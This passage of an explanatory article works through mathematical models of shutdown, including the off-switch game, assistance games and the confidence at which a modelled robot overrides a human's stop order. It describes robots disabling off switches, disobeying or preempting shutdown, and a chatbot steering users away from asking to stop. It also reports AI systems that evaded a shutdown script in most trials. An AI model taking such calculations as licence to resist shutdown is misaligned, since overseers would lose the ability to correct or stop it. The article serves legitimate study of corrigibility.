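# Mathematical models of a robot that can override a human's shutdown instruction

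## Why a robot might override a shutdown order, and what a model of this contains

Shutdown models are small mathematical models of a person who can order a machine to stop and a machine that can stop or carry on. AI researchers have worked on them since the mid-2010s, using decision theory and game theory. They want to know when a machine has a reason to accept the order, and what a designer would have to change to give it that reason.

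Suppose a gardening robot meant to help its owner is about to cut down an old pear tree. The tree shades her vegetable beds, and she has complained about that all summer, but now she tells the robot to stop. It can comply or override her, either by ignoring the order or by disabling its off switch beforehand. If the robot's only purpose is to serve her, and its estimates favour cutting down the tree, it isn't obvious that it should stop.

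### Staying on as a means to an end

The oldest argument in this area concerns a simpler robot, with a fixed goal that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized a point he had first published in 2008: a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. On his lecture slides, he argues that the robot must disable its off-switch because it must fetch the coffee and can't do so if it's dead.

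*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. The coffee robot's utility depends only on its goal, say 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. *Expected utility* is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If there is a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off on the way, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.99, and disabling it has 1. A robot that maximizes expected utility therefore disables the switch. Russell defended a harsher version of this argument, in which the robot can switch off the human, in a 2019 online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. ("Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals give reasons for the same subgoals, such as staying on.) He pointed out that the result holds however small the chance of shutdown is, and that the robot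 needs no emotion or survival instinct to act this way.

Russell's opponents hold that machines will resist only if people build them to. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, Tony Zador and Yann LeCun traced the survival instinct to natural selection, which AI systems never went through. That may be true, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which has no such instinct. Their replies in the debate were better. Zador objected that attacking humans is risky because they may retaliate. For example, if disabling the switch carries a 2% risk of ruining the errand, disabling it is worth only 0.98, and the robot should leave the switch alone. Russell answered that his claim was about the model as he defined it, and the claim is correct for that model.

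LeCun objected that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a bare goal. Maarten Boudry developed this objection in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (Human Progress, 2026). He notes that no chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver mate, because its goal covers one game or even one move. Designers can make goals conditional and limited in time, and can add a clause that gives zero reward for any resistance to shutdown. With that clause, disabling the switch scores 0 and leaving it alone scores 0.99, so the coffee robot leaves it alone.

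So the two sides mostly agree about the deduction but disagree about which goals people will build. Russell's evidence was that companies get objectives wrong all the time, as when Facebook maximised clicks and then had to stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even if staying on helps with some goal, a robot with several goals won't necessarily resist shutdown, since one of those goals may be to respect human preferences, which may favour allowing the shutdown.

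A designer could go further and make the human's good the robot's only goal, but while this changes the calculation, it doesn't settle the question about the pear tree.

### What an order does to a belief

From here on, utility means how good an outcome is for the human, and shutdown has utility 0. Suppose felling the tree has utility +10 if the owner would enjoy the light, and −30 if the tree matters to her for some reason the robot never learned. The *robot's belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to these possibilities. If it assigns 80% to the first and 20% to the second, the expected utility of felling is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2. This is greater than 0, so the robot would fell the tree if she gave no order.

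Now she says stop. The robot *updates* on this using Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how likely the order would be if that possibility were true. Suppose she would say stop in 90% of the cases where felling is bad for her, and also in 10% of the cases where it is good, perhaps because the saw startled her. The weights are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "bad" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "good", so the probability of "bad" rises from 20% to about 69%. Felling now has an expected utility of about −17.7. The robot stops because the order is evidence that felling is bad for her, although its goal is unchanged and it has no rule requiring it to obey.

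Two variations show how much this depends on the numbers.

| Case | Chance that felling is bad, before the order | After the order | Expected utility of felling, after | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner as described | 20% | 69% | −17.7 | stops |
| Stop signal from a faulty remote, equally likely either way | 20% | 20% | +2 | carries on |
| Owner as described, robot 99% sure at the start | 1% | 8% | +6.7 | carries on |

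The faulty remote gives the robot no information about the tree, so the robot has no reason to obey it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) similarly contrasts a human at the switch with a bolt of lightning.

The last row is troubling because the robot has the right goal, listens to its owner and reasons correctly, but still fells the tree. Whether this helps her depends on whether its 99% confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that robots this confident are right 99% of the time. If it is, overriding her when she says stop leaves her 6.7 better off on average. If robots that are "99% sure" are right only 80% of the time, overriding her leaves her 17.7 worse off on average, and the robot can't detect the mistake from its own calculation.

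### The assistance game

The general form of this set-up is the *assistance game*. In game theory, a game is any situation in which the outcome for one player depends on the choices of others. It has hidden information when one player has observed something that another hasn't, such as her own cards in poker. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a version for a human and a robot. Only the human knows what she wants, but the robot receives the same payoff as she does. Both also know the starting probabilities over what she might want. On this account, a robot that watches people in the morning should get better at making sure they have coffee, rather than come to want coffee for itself.

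The shared payoff changes how each side should act, as a small example from that paper shows. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human privately values each paperclip at θ, between 0 and 1, and each staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that took this as a strong preference would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to give up 0.04 and make one of each, provided the robot understands her choice and makes 50 of each. The shared payoff thus gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though neither has that as a goal.

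An order to stop is also evidence of what the human wants, and it takes little effort to give. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game in which the human's message includes a shutdown command as well as her preferences, and the robot gains one action that blocks its shutdown and another that causes it. Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate how an order can change preferences. The dog would rather eat something he has found in the street, but once told to drop it, he would rather drop it. Similarly, a robot that would rather keep running can come to prefer shutdown once someone asks for it, because the request is a credible sign that continuing may end badly.

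How much weight the robot gives a shutdown order depends on its model of the person giving it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates two conditions for the robot to defer. Its uncertainty must be calibrated, and it must treat human interventions as informative. A less obvious condition is that the robot can't get the same information elsewhere. If it can, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself, and only then decide whether to shut down.

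Even a human who acts sensibly can fail to show a robot what she wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, while for the other shape, an L, the side and the top are equally good. If the robot initially assigns her shape a 25% probability and she places a block at the side, that probability rises only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 40%, so the robot finishes the L. It would also have finished the L if she had placed the block on top. Whenever the robot's initial probability for her shape is below one third, no move of hers prevents the wrong result. This happens because the robot assumes she builds as if she were alone. The paper shows that a robot can overcome this limit if it expects her to choose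 her moves partly to inform it.

### What a model has to specify

The pear tree needed five kinds of assumption, and every model of this sort needs them in some form.

- Who moves, and when. The owner might speak before she knows the robot's plan, or after. In the off-switch game, the best-known model, the robot goes first and can act, shut itself off or wait for her decision.
- What each outcome is worth, here +10, −30 and 0. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this already assumes too much. If some human values have no common scale, a person may have no true utility function, and a robot that is unsure *which* function she has is not thereby allowing for the chance that she has none.
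- What each side knows. The owner knew what the tree meant to her. In another model the robot might know something too, for instance that the trunk is rotten.
- How the human errs. A *rational* human permits the action exactly when it is good for her. A *noisily rational* one makes random mistakes, but fewer of them when more is at stake. Some people are worse judges than that: the paper on the off-switch game gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the child a big red off switch.
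- How the robot chooses. The usual rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. Some designs alter the robot's utilities so that it is indifferent to shutdown.

Changing any of these can reverse the answer, as the table showed for the third and fourth. A claim that a helpful robot will (or won't) accept shutdown is therefore not very informative unless its author specifies each item on the list.

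### What such a model can establish

The result of a shutdown model is a conditional statement about what a robot that maximises expected utility does, given particular moves, payoffs, beliefs and errors. Readers can check this result mathematically. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple two-person puzzle that represents many messier conflicts. They expect their game's main lesson to carry over to cases with more people, more machines and more time, but this is a judgement that the proofs don't cover.

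Other work tests existing AI systems instead of modelling hypothetical ones. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI systems a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the systems were told to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, later found that telling three leading systems *how* to shut themselves down removed the resistance entirely, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions.

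These figures neither confirm nor refute a theorem about the off-switch game. The experiment recorded what the systems did but did not measure the probability they assigned to the user being better off if the systems continued, and it is not clear that they assign one at all. Without that probability, nobody can say where a real system would fall in the table above.

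## Setting the moves, the payoffs and who knows what

The owner of the pear tree gave her order when the robot was about to cut. The off-switch game starts a little earlier, before anyone has spoken, when the robot can still prevent her order from having any effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the game small enough to solve by hand, with two players who each move at most once.

The robot is considering one action, whose utility for the human is U. U is positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. The robot moves first and has three options.

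1. It can act at once. Disabling the switch belongs here, and so does any other way of going round her. She gets U.
2. It can defer, by telling her what it would like to do and waiting.
3. It can shut itself off, which gives her 0.

The human moves only if the robot defers. She can then permit the action and get U, or switch the robot off and get 0.

| | She would permit the action | She would switch the robot off |
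|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | U | U |
| Robot defers | U | 0 |
| Robot shuts itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot and the human get the same payoff in every cell, but only the human knows U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models this by adding a third player, Nature, who picks U at random and shows it only to the human before the robot moves. The robot has to choose its move based on its belief about U.

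The game assumes that the human can't tell the robot what she wants beforehand because she can't write down her utility function, though she can judge a particular proposal when she sees it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew her utility function exactly could lack some fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous.

### Deriving the incentive to defer

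The function π(U) gives the probability that the human permits an action worth U to her, and E[…] denotes the average over the robot's belief about U. Acting is worth E[U] and shutting off is worth 0. Deferring is worth E[π(U)·U], because she gets U when she permits the action and 0 when she doesn't.

The *incentive to defer*, Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the robot's best alternative:

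Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences, so the same quantity is

Δ = min{ E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)·U] }

The first term compares deferring with acting. Their results differ only if she would switch the robot off, which has probability 1 − π(U). In that case, deferring changes her payoff from U to 0, which is a gain if U is negative. The second term compares deferring with shutdown, whose results differ only if she would permit the action.

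Now suppose she is rational, so that π(U) is 1 when U is at least 0 and 0 when U is negative. (If she sometimes errs, the result can change.) Only bad actions now contribute to the first term. It becomes the probability that the action is bad times the average size of the loss when it is, which we can call the expected loss, L. Only good actions contribute to the second term, which becomes the expected gain, G. So

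Δ = min{L, G}

Neither L nor G can be negative, so Δ can't be negative either. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, L and G are both positive, so Δ is positive and deferring is the robot's only best move. This proves the central theorem of the off-switch game. The robot can reason that the action must be good for the human if she lets it go ahead and bad for her if she switches it off, so it can accept either decision.

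### A worked example

Suppose the robot proposes to prune its owner's roses. It assigns a probability of 0.9 that pruning is worth +10 to her and 0.1 that it is worth −10.

| Robot's move | If the action is good (90%) | If the action is bad (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 8 |
| Shut itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Δ is 9 − 8 = 1, which is the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing 10. The robot defers even though it is 90% sure that she will say yes.

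In each column of the table, deferring does at least as well as either alternative. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend much on how the robot weighs good and bad cases, and a robot that gave most weight to the worst case would also defer.

If the robot becomes certain that the action is good, L and Δ both drop to 0. Acting and deferring are then both worth 10, so the robot has no reason either to disable the switch or to leave it alone. If asking took even a minute of the human's time, the robot would act without asking.

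Comparing a few more beliefs helps show what changes Δ between these cases. Two come from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), which takes up Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, and in the other, anything between −10 and 90. The pear tree from before is still worth +10 or −30, but its owner is now rational.

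| Robot's belief | G | L | Act | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roses, 90% good | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Roses, certainly good | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Roses, 20% good | 2 | 8 | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| Pear tree, 80% good | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Pear tree, 99% good | 9.9 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| Hotel, −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Hotel, −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

Rob in the last row and the rose robot are both 90% sure that the action is good, and Rob has much more to gain. Yet his Δ is half as large, because the hotel can't turn out very badly. When the robot favours acting, Δ is the expected loss the human avoids by being able to say no, so it depends on the size of the possible losses as well as their probability.

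When the robot thinks the roses are probably better left alone, its best option other than asking is to shut itself off. It still prefers to ask, since she may know that cutting them back is a good idea. So the robot has no incentive to switch itself off in this game, either.

In the earlier example, the robot was 99% sure about the pear tree and felled it against its owner's order. If the only change is that the owner is rational, and so no longer says stop by mistake, Δ is 0.3 and the robot defers.

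The general formula that Wängberg and colleagues derive implies that, to compare its options, a robot facing a rational human needs only three numbers from its belief about the action's value: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good, and its average value when it is bad.

### Why asking cannot hurt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner of the argument. Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in a note he never published.

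The proof starts with the option X that you would choose now. You can still choose X after seeing the evidence, whatever it turns out to be, and the expected utility of X, averaged over everything you might learn, equals its expected utility today. So if you wait and then pick the best option, your expected utility is at least as high as if you chose X now, and higher if some of the evidence would make you switch.

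A rational human's answer is evidence of this kind, because the robot can learn from it whether U is positive. If the rose robot could hear her answer and then choose for itself, it would cut after a yes and stop after a no. This policy is worth 9, the same as deferring.

Deferring is different from learning, though. Neth stresses that a robot that has deferred to Alice can't book the hotel after she says no. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is free to ignore what it learns, which a robot that has deferred is not. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can hurt an agent only if the agent has to act on it. If Alice is rational, having to obey her doesn't make the robot worse off, because it would have done as she said anyway.

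Neth also doubts that real AI systems would meet the conditions of Good's theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sensible machine might give some probability to updating incorrectly. It can then have good reason to refuse free information.

This objection is much weaker if the human's answer takes effect automatically, for instance because the switch cuts the power. The robot then has nothing to update, and the column-by-column comparison above is enough to make it defer. Neth concedes in a footnote that the objection depends on how one reads the game. The objection applies if the robot hears the answer and must then decide how to respond.

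### Replacing the human with a chance event

The theorem depends on a link between her decision and U. Suppose a random process replaces her, such as lightning that sometimes disables the robot, and the action goes ahead with probability p whether it is good or bad. Deferring is then worth p × E[U].

For the roses, deferring is worth 8p, which is 4 if the device lets half of all actions through and 7.92 if it lets 99% through. Acting at once is worth 8. If E[U] is instead −6, deferring is worth −6p and shutting off is worth 0. In general, p × E[U] lies between E[U] and 0, so deferring is never worth more than both acting at once and shutting off. At best it ties with the better of the two, when the device always does what the robot would have done anyway or when E[U] is exactly 0.

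The loss comes from the robot having to act on the device's verdict, which contains no information about the roses. A robot free to ignore the verdict would still get 8, so this doesn't contradict Good's theorem.

A designer can bring about something similar by accident. In much of AI research, programmers replace an agent's uncertain reward with its average, because an agent that can't learn more about the reward will behave the same either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an off switch breaks this assumption, since a human who presses it reveals something about the reward. With this shortcut, the rose robot would treat the action as worth exactly 8. Even with the same roses and the same owner, L would vanish and Δ would fall from 1 to 0.

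### Disabling the switch beforehand, or disobeying afterwards

"Override" covers two kinds of behaviour, which different papers model. In the off-switch game, the robot must decide about the switch before the human has spoken. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, keep the same three moves and prove the rational-human result again for a robot that first learns the human's preferences from a set of her choices. They interpret any case where deferring isn't optimal as the robot disabling its switch, which fits a robot that would rather act but hardly fits one that would rather shut down.

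Elliott Thornley's 2024 model, which Thorstad reviews, also has the robot move first. Someone will press a shutdown button with a certain probability, which the robot can raise or lower. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a robot that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one. The rose robot also prefers no press (+10) to a press (0), but it leaves the switch alone because preventing a press would turn that 0 into −10. Interfering therefore changes the outcomes, which it would not do if lightning pressed the button.

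In other models, the human gives an order before the robot acts. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) let the human order any action, and the robot then follows the order or does something else. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she is rational, her order is the best action under any preferences that could have led her to give it, so the robot can't improve on it, even if it is still unsure what she prefers.

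In the plain off-switch game the timing turns out not to matter. The advantage of deferring over acting, the first term in the formula for Δ, can also be written as

Pr(stop) × (−E[U | stop])

where Pr(stop) is the probability that she would switch the robot off, and E[U | stop] is what the robot would expect from the action after learning that. If she has any chance of saying stop, this is positive exactly when E[U | stop] is below 0, which is also when the robot would obey an order already given. So a robot that would rather act than leave her the switch would also disobey her if it could. The original owner of the pear tree, who sometimes said stop by mistake, gives a check. Her order lowered the value of felling to −17.7, and she had a 26% chance of giving it, so leaving her the switch is worth about 4.6 more than acting at once. For the robot that was 99% sure, her order left felling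 at +6.7. She had a 10.8% chance of giving it, and leaving her the switch is worth about 0.7 *less*.

A robot that would obey a shutdown press can still have a reason to prevent one if its payoff depends on whether the button is pressed. Suppose a robot gets 8 for finishing its work if nobody presses the button, while after a press it gets 1 for shutting down and 0 for anything else. It will obey a press, since 1 is more than 0, but it has a reason to hide the button, since it can get 8 if nobody presses it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, therefore use a model with three steps, in which the robot acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the robot acts again. They list as separate requirements that the robot shut down when someone presses the button and that it have no incentive to prevent the press.

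They can also differ when the robot is unable to disobey. In one example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), the programmers have hard-wired a robot to carry out any shutdown order it receives. The robot knows this, and because its goal contains an error, it takes a route on which nobody can give the order.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) build a more general model in which the robot makes one decision before the human's request and one after. Their example is a chatbot whose goal is to keep a user talking. It can steer the conversation so that she never asks to stop, and if she does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on. They treat the decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate variables. A robot that has set up helper programs may decide to obey but be unable to shut everything down, and a human can cut the power without the robot's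 agreement.

### What the game leaves out

The rational-human theorem is very general about the robot's belief, but the game around it is simple in several ways.

- There is only one decision. The robot has no earlier answers to learn from, and she never gets tired of its questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also leave out a second human, a cost for disabling the switch, and any doubt on her part about what the robot plans to do.
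- Asking is free. She gets the same U whether the robot acts alone or waits for her permission. Neth notes that Good's theorem also needs the question to leave her preferences as they were. If Rob's way of proposing the hotel makes Alice want it, the theorem no longer covers the case, and Rob may have a reason to make her easier to please.
- The payoff is shared, as in every assistance game, so the robot doesn't serve its manufacturer on the side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the pair to a company and an employee, a relationship economists have studied at length, except that here the two sides have no built-in conflict.
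- She knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that if the robot has seen something she hasn't, it may act without asking even though she is perfectly rational.
- Shutdown is worth 0. Benavoli and colleagues replace this with the utility of the status quo, such as the best risotto recipe the human already knows, which the robot may also be unsure about. Then only the difference between the action and the status quo matters. If stopping a car on the motorway is worth −50, a rational passenger will permit an action worth −10. The robot may also be able to change what shutdown is worth. Carey and Everitt describe a loophole in which a machine makes itself so indispensable that a careful user has no reason to turn it off.
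- She is the only source of information about U. If the rose robot could disable the switch and still find out for itself, that would be worth 9 too, and Δ would be 0 although the robot started with real doubts.

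## Setting the robot's confidence and finding where compliance ends

A robot that faces a rational human never loses by deferring, however confident it is. Real people make mistakes, and a robot that accounts for this may have reason to override them. How confident it must be to override them depends on how often they are right and how much is at stake.

### A human who is sometimes wrong

Suppose the robot's action gains the human g with probability p and otherwise loses her l. She judges the action correctly with probability h, whether it is good or bad. She permits it if she judges it good and stops it otherwise.

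Acting at once is worth pg − (1 − p)l. If the robot defers, she gets the gain only when she recognises a good action, and suffers the loss only when she misses a bad one, so deferring is worth phg − (1 − p)(1 − h)l. The difference between deferring and acting is

(1 − p)hl − p(1 − h)g

which is the expected saving from the bad actions she stops, minus the expected cost of the good ones she stops by mistake. Deferring is at least as good as acting when

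h/(1 − h) ≥ pg / ((1 − p)l)

The left side is the odds that she is right. The right side is the expected gain from acting divided by the expected loss, or G/L in the earlier notation. If the possible gain and loss are the same size, the condition becomes h ≥ p, so the robot defers when she is at least as likely to be right as it is.

If the robot is 95% sure and the stakes are equal, the human has to be right 95% of the time for the robot to comply. If the loss would be ten times the gain, G/L is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and she needs to be right only about 66% of the time. The robot is equally confident in both cases, but in the second it accepts orders from someone who is wrong about a third of the time, because the few bad actions she stops would do so much harm.

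When G is smaller than L, the robot's best alternative is to shut itself off, and the condition for deferring is h/(1 − h) ≥ L/G. The table applies both conditions to the roses, the pear tree and the hotel.

| Robot's belief | G/L | Best alternative to deferring | How often the human must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roses, 90% good | 9 | act | 90% |
| Roses, 20% good | 0.25 | shut off | 80% |
| Pear tree, 80% good | 1.33 | act | 57% |
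| Pear tree, 99% good | 33 | act | 97% |
| Hotel, −40 to 60 | 2.25 | act | 69% |
| Hotel, −10 to 90 | 81 | act | 98.8% |

The pear tree's original owner was right 90% of the time. The robot that was 80% sure stopped for her because 90% is well above its threshold of 57%, but the robot that was 99% sure had a threshold of 97% and didn't stop. With an owner this accurate, a robot starts ignoring the instruction to stop when it is about 96.4% sure.

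The last row matches a calculation by Neth, who finds that Rob books the expensive hotel without asking once the chance of a misleading answer from Alice exceeds about 1.2%. That is a low error rate for a person. Neth notes that Rob may mishear Alice, and that she may deceive herself about what she wants or have a strategic reason to mislead him. Training Rob to assume that people never mislead would be a poor solution, because it would make him bad at any task that needs a realistic picture of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

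However small the human's error rate, some level of confidence is high enough for the robot to override her. At equal stakes, a robot that is 99.99% sure overrides anyone who is wrong more often than once in 10,000 decisions. If it is completely certain that the action is worth U > 0, then

Δ = −U(1 − π(U))

where π(U) is again the probability that she permits the action. This is negative if there is any chance that she would say no. (The 2017 paper on the off-switch game prints this formula with its positive and negative cases swapped.) Benavoli and colleagues reach the same result in their version of the game: if the human sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it has some doubt.

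The toddler in the self-driving car is an extreme case. Suppose the car is 99% sure that it should drive on to preschool, and driving on when something is wrong would be 20 times as bad as arriving is good. Then G/L is 0.99/0.2, or about 5, and the child would have to be right 83% of the time about when to press the shutdown button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the case is different for an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

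A competent adult can also judge poorly when caught off guard. In a podcast interview with AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a driver who suddenly has to take over from the car. While the driver is still working out what is happening, the car's best guess may be better than anything the driver would do. So h depends on the situation as well as the person, and a designer can raise it by giving people more time or better information.

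A robot has no reason to ask a human who answers by tossing a coin (h = ½). In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to several agents and prove that this still holds in one of their models, where a robot defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human what to do.

Averaged over many such games with two possible actions, the boundary between asking and acting is nearly a straight line, much like h = p. In another model, two robots are unsure whether their interests conflict. In some cases, a robot in this model becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational.

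When Dable-Heath and colleagues reduce their model to the original game with one robot, they keep the probability that the action is good and the probability that the human judges correctly, but drop the sizes of the gain and the loss. They argue that the robot's best move depends only on which outcome is better. This is true if the robot knows which outcome it will get, but not if it is unsure. In the 95% example above, making the loss ten times larger lowered the required accuracy from 95% to 66% without changing which outcome was better.

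### After the human has said stop

The same threshold applies if the robot decides only after she has said stop, because the timing makes no difference in the off-switch game. After the order, the possibilities that the action is good and that it is bad have weights p(1 − h) and (1 − p)h, so the robot overrides her if

p(1 − h)g > (1 − p)hl

This is the condition for acting without asking, rearranged.

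Take the rose robot, which is 90% sure that pruning is worth +10 rather than −10.

| How often she is right | Probability that pruning is good, after "stop" | Expected utility of pruning, after "stop" | Robot's response | Δ before she speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | +3.8 | overrides | −1 |
| 95% | 32% | −3.6 | obeys | +0.5 |

In both rows the order makes the robot less confident, but in the first row the drop is too small to make it comply. Good actions are nine times as common as bad ones here, so even with a modest error rate, this human stops more good actions than bad ones. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

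Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, calls this "calculated deference" and says it makes him nervous. He wants a robot to stop when told to, even if it thinks stopping is a bad idea, because it may be mistaken about what people want.

A robot that would override a human can still be willing to listen to her first. In Neth's example, if Alice misleads Rob 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to her and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob books regardless of her answer.

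The difference is clearer if the rose robot's owner is right only 5% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth −0.5, and ignoring her is worth 8. But her answers are very informative, so a robot that may listen and then choose does the opposite of what she says and gets 8.5.

### A belief with a whole range of values

An action can usually turn out in more than two ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot's belief about U be a *normal distribution*, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and spread σ. They also use a noisily rational human, who permits an action worth U with probability

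π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

If β is 1, she permits an action worth +3 about 95% of the time, one worth +1 about 73% of the time, and one worth −3 about 5% of the time. She becomes rational as β approaches 0, and her choice approaches a fair coin toss as β grows without limit.

To find Δ, we need the value of deferring, E[U·π(U)]. A normal density f has a useful property:

(U − μ)·f(U) = −σ²·f′(U)

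Multiplying both sides by π(U) and integrating by parts gives

E[(U − μ)·π(U)] = σ²·E[π′(U)]

where π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. Deferring is therefore worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The best alternative is worth μ if μ is positive and 0 if it isn't. Subtracting it gives

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

A *correction* is a decision by the human that goes against the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so she corrects it by saying stop. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting the action go ahead.

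The term |μ| × Pr(correction) is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's corrections came at random. The term σ²E[π′] is the benefit the robot gets because her corrections are not random. It is large when the robot has a lot to learn (σ is large) and her decisions respond strongly to how good the action is (the slope is steep). It is 0 if the robot has no doubt (σ = 0) or if she decides by tossing a coin. If she were on average less likely to permit better actions, it would be negative, and the robot would never defer.

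For the noisily rational human, the slope is π(1 − π)/β, which is small if β is large. It is also small if she is almost sure to give the same answer whatever the action is worth, because the robot then learns little from her answer.

### Where compliance ends

The numbers are easier to calculate with a slightly different kind of noise. Suppose she perceives the action's value with a normal error of spread τ and permits the action if what she perceives is positive. Write s for √(σ² + τ²), φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the standard normal probability of falling below a given value. Then

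Δ = (σ²/s)·φ(μ/s) − |μ|·Φ(−|μ|/s)

and setting τ = 0 gives the rational human. The table uses μ = 1, so the robot's best guess is always to act.

| σ | Chance that the action is good | Δ, rational human | Benefit of informed corrections (τ = 1) | Cost if corrections were random (τ = 1) | Δ, noisy human (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.186 | −0.126 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.083 | 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.020 |
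| 2 | 69.1% | 0.396 | 0.646 | 0.327 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 59.9% | 1.145 | 1.503 | 0.404 | 1.099 |

With the noisy human, Δ becomes negative as the robot becomes more confident. A robot with σ = 0.5 expects the action to be bad in only 2.3% of cases but expects her to say stop in 18.6% of cases, so most of her corrections would be mistakes.

Compliance ends near σ = 1.07, when the robot is about 82% sure that the action is good. If the human's noise is half as large (τ = 0.5), compliance ends near σ = 0.74, when the robot is 91% sure, and if it is twice as large (τ = 2), near σ = 1.54, when the robot is 74% sure. In *The Off Switch*, the slides of an early talk, Hadfield-Menell gives designers the corresponding rule that the worse the human's judgement, the more uncertainty the robot needs to stay correctable.

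The point where compliance ends depends on what the human has to judge. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, she perceives both the proposed action and the status quo with normal noise. If each judgement has noise of spread 1, her comparison of the two has a spread of √2, and compliance ends near σ = 1.28 instead of 1.07. Showing her clearly what will happen if the robot stops could therefore make the robot more willing to stop.

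All of this assumes that the robot leans towards acting. If μ is −1, the values of Δ are the same, but a robot that doesn't defer shuts itself off. If μ is exactly 0, corrections lose nothing on average, and the robot always does at least as well by deferring.

The slides also cover a human who makes no random errors but uses the wrong cut-off, permitting an action only if it is worth more than some value c. For a robot with μ = 1 and σ = 1, deferring stops being worthwhile when c rises above about 0.7, because she then rejects too many actions that would have been somewhat good for her. A cut-off below 0 never makes deferring worse than acting, because every action she stops is bad for her.

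### Beliefs that are not normal

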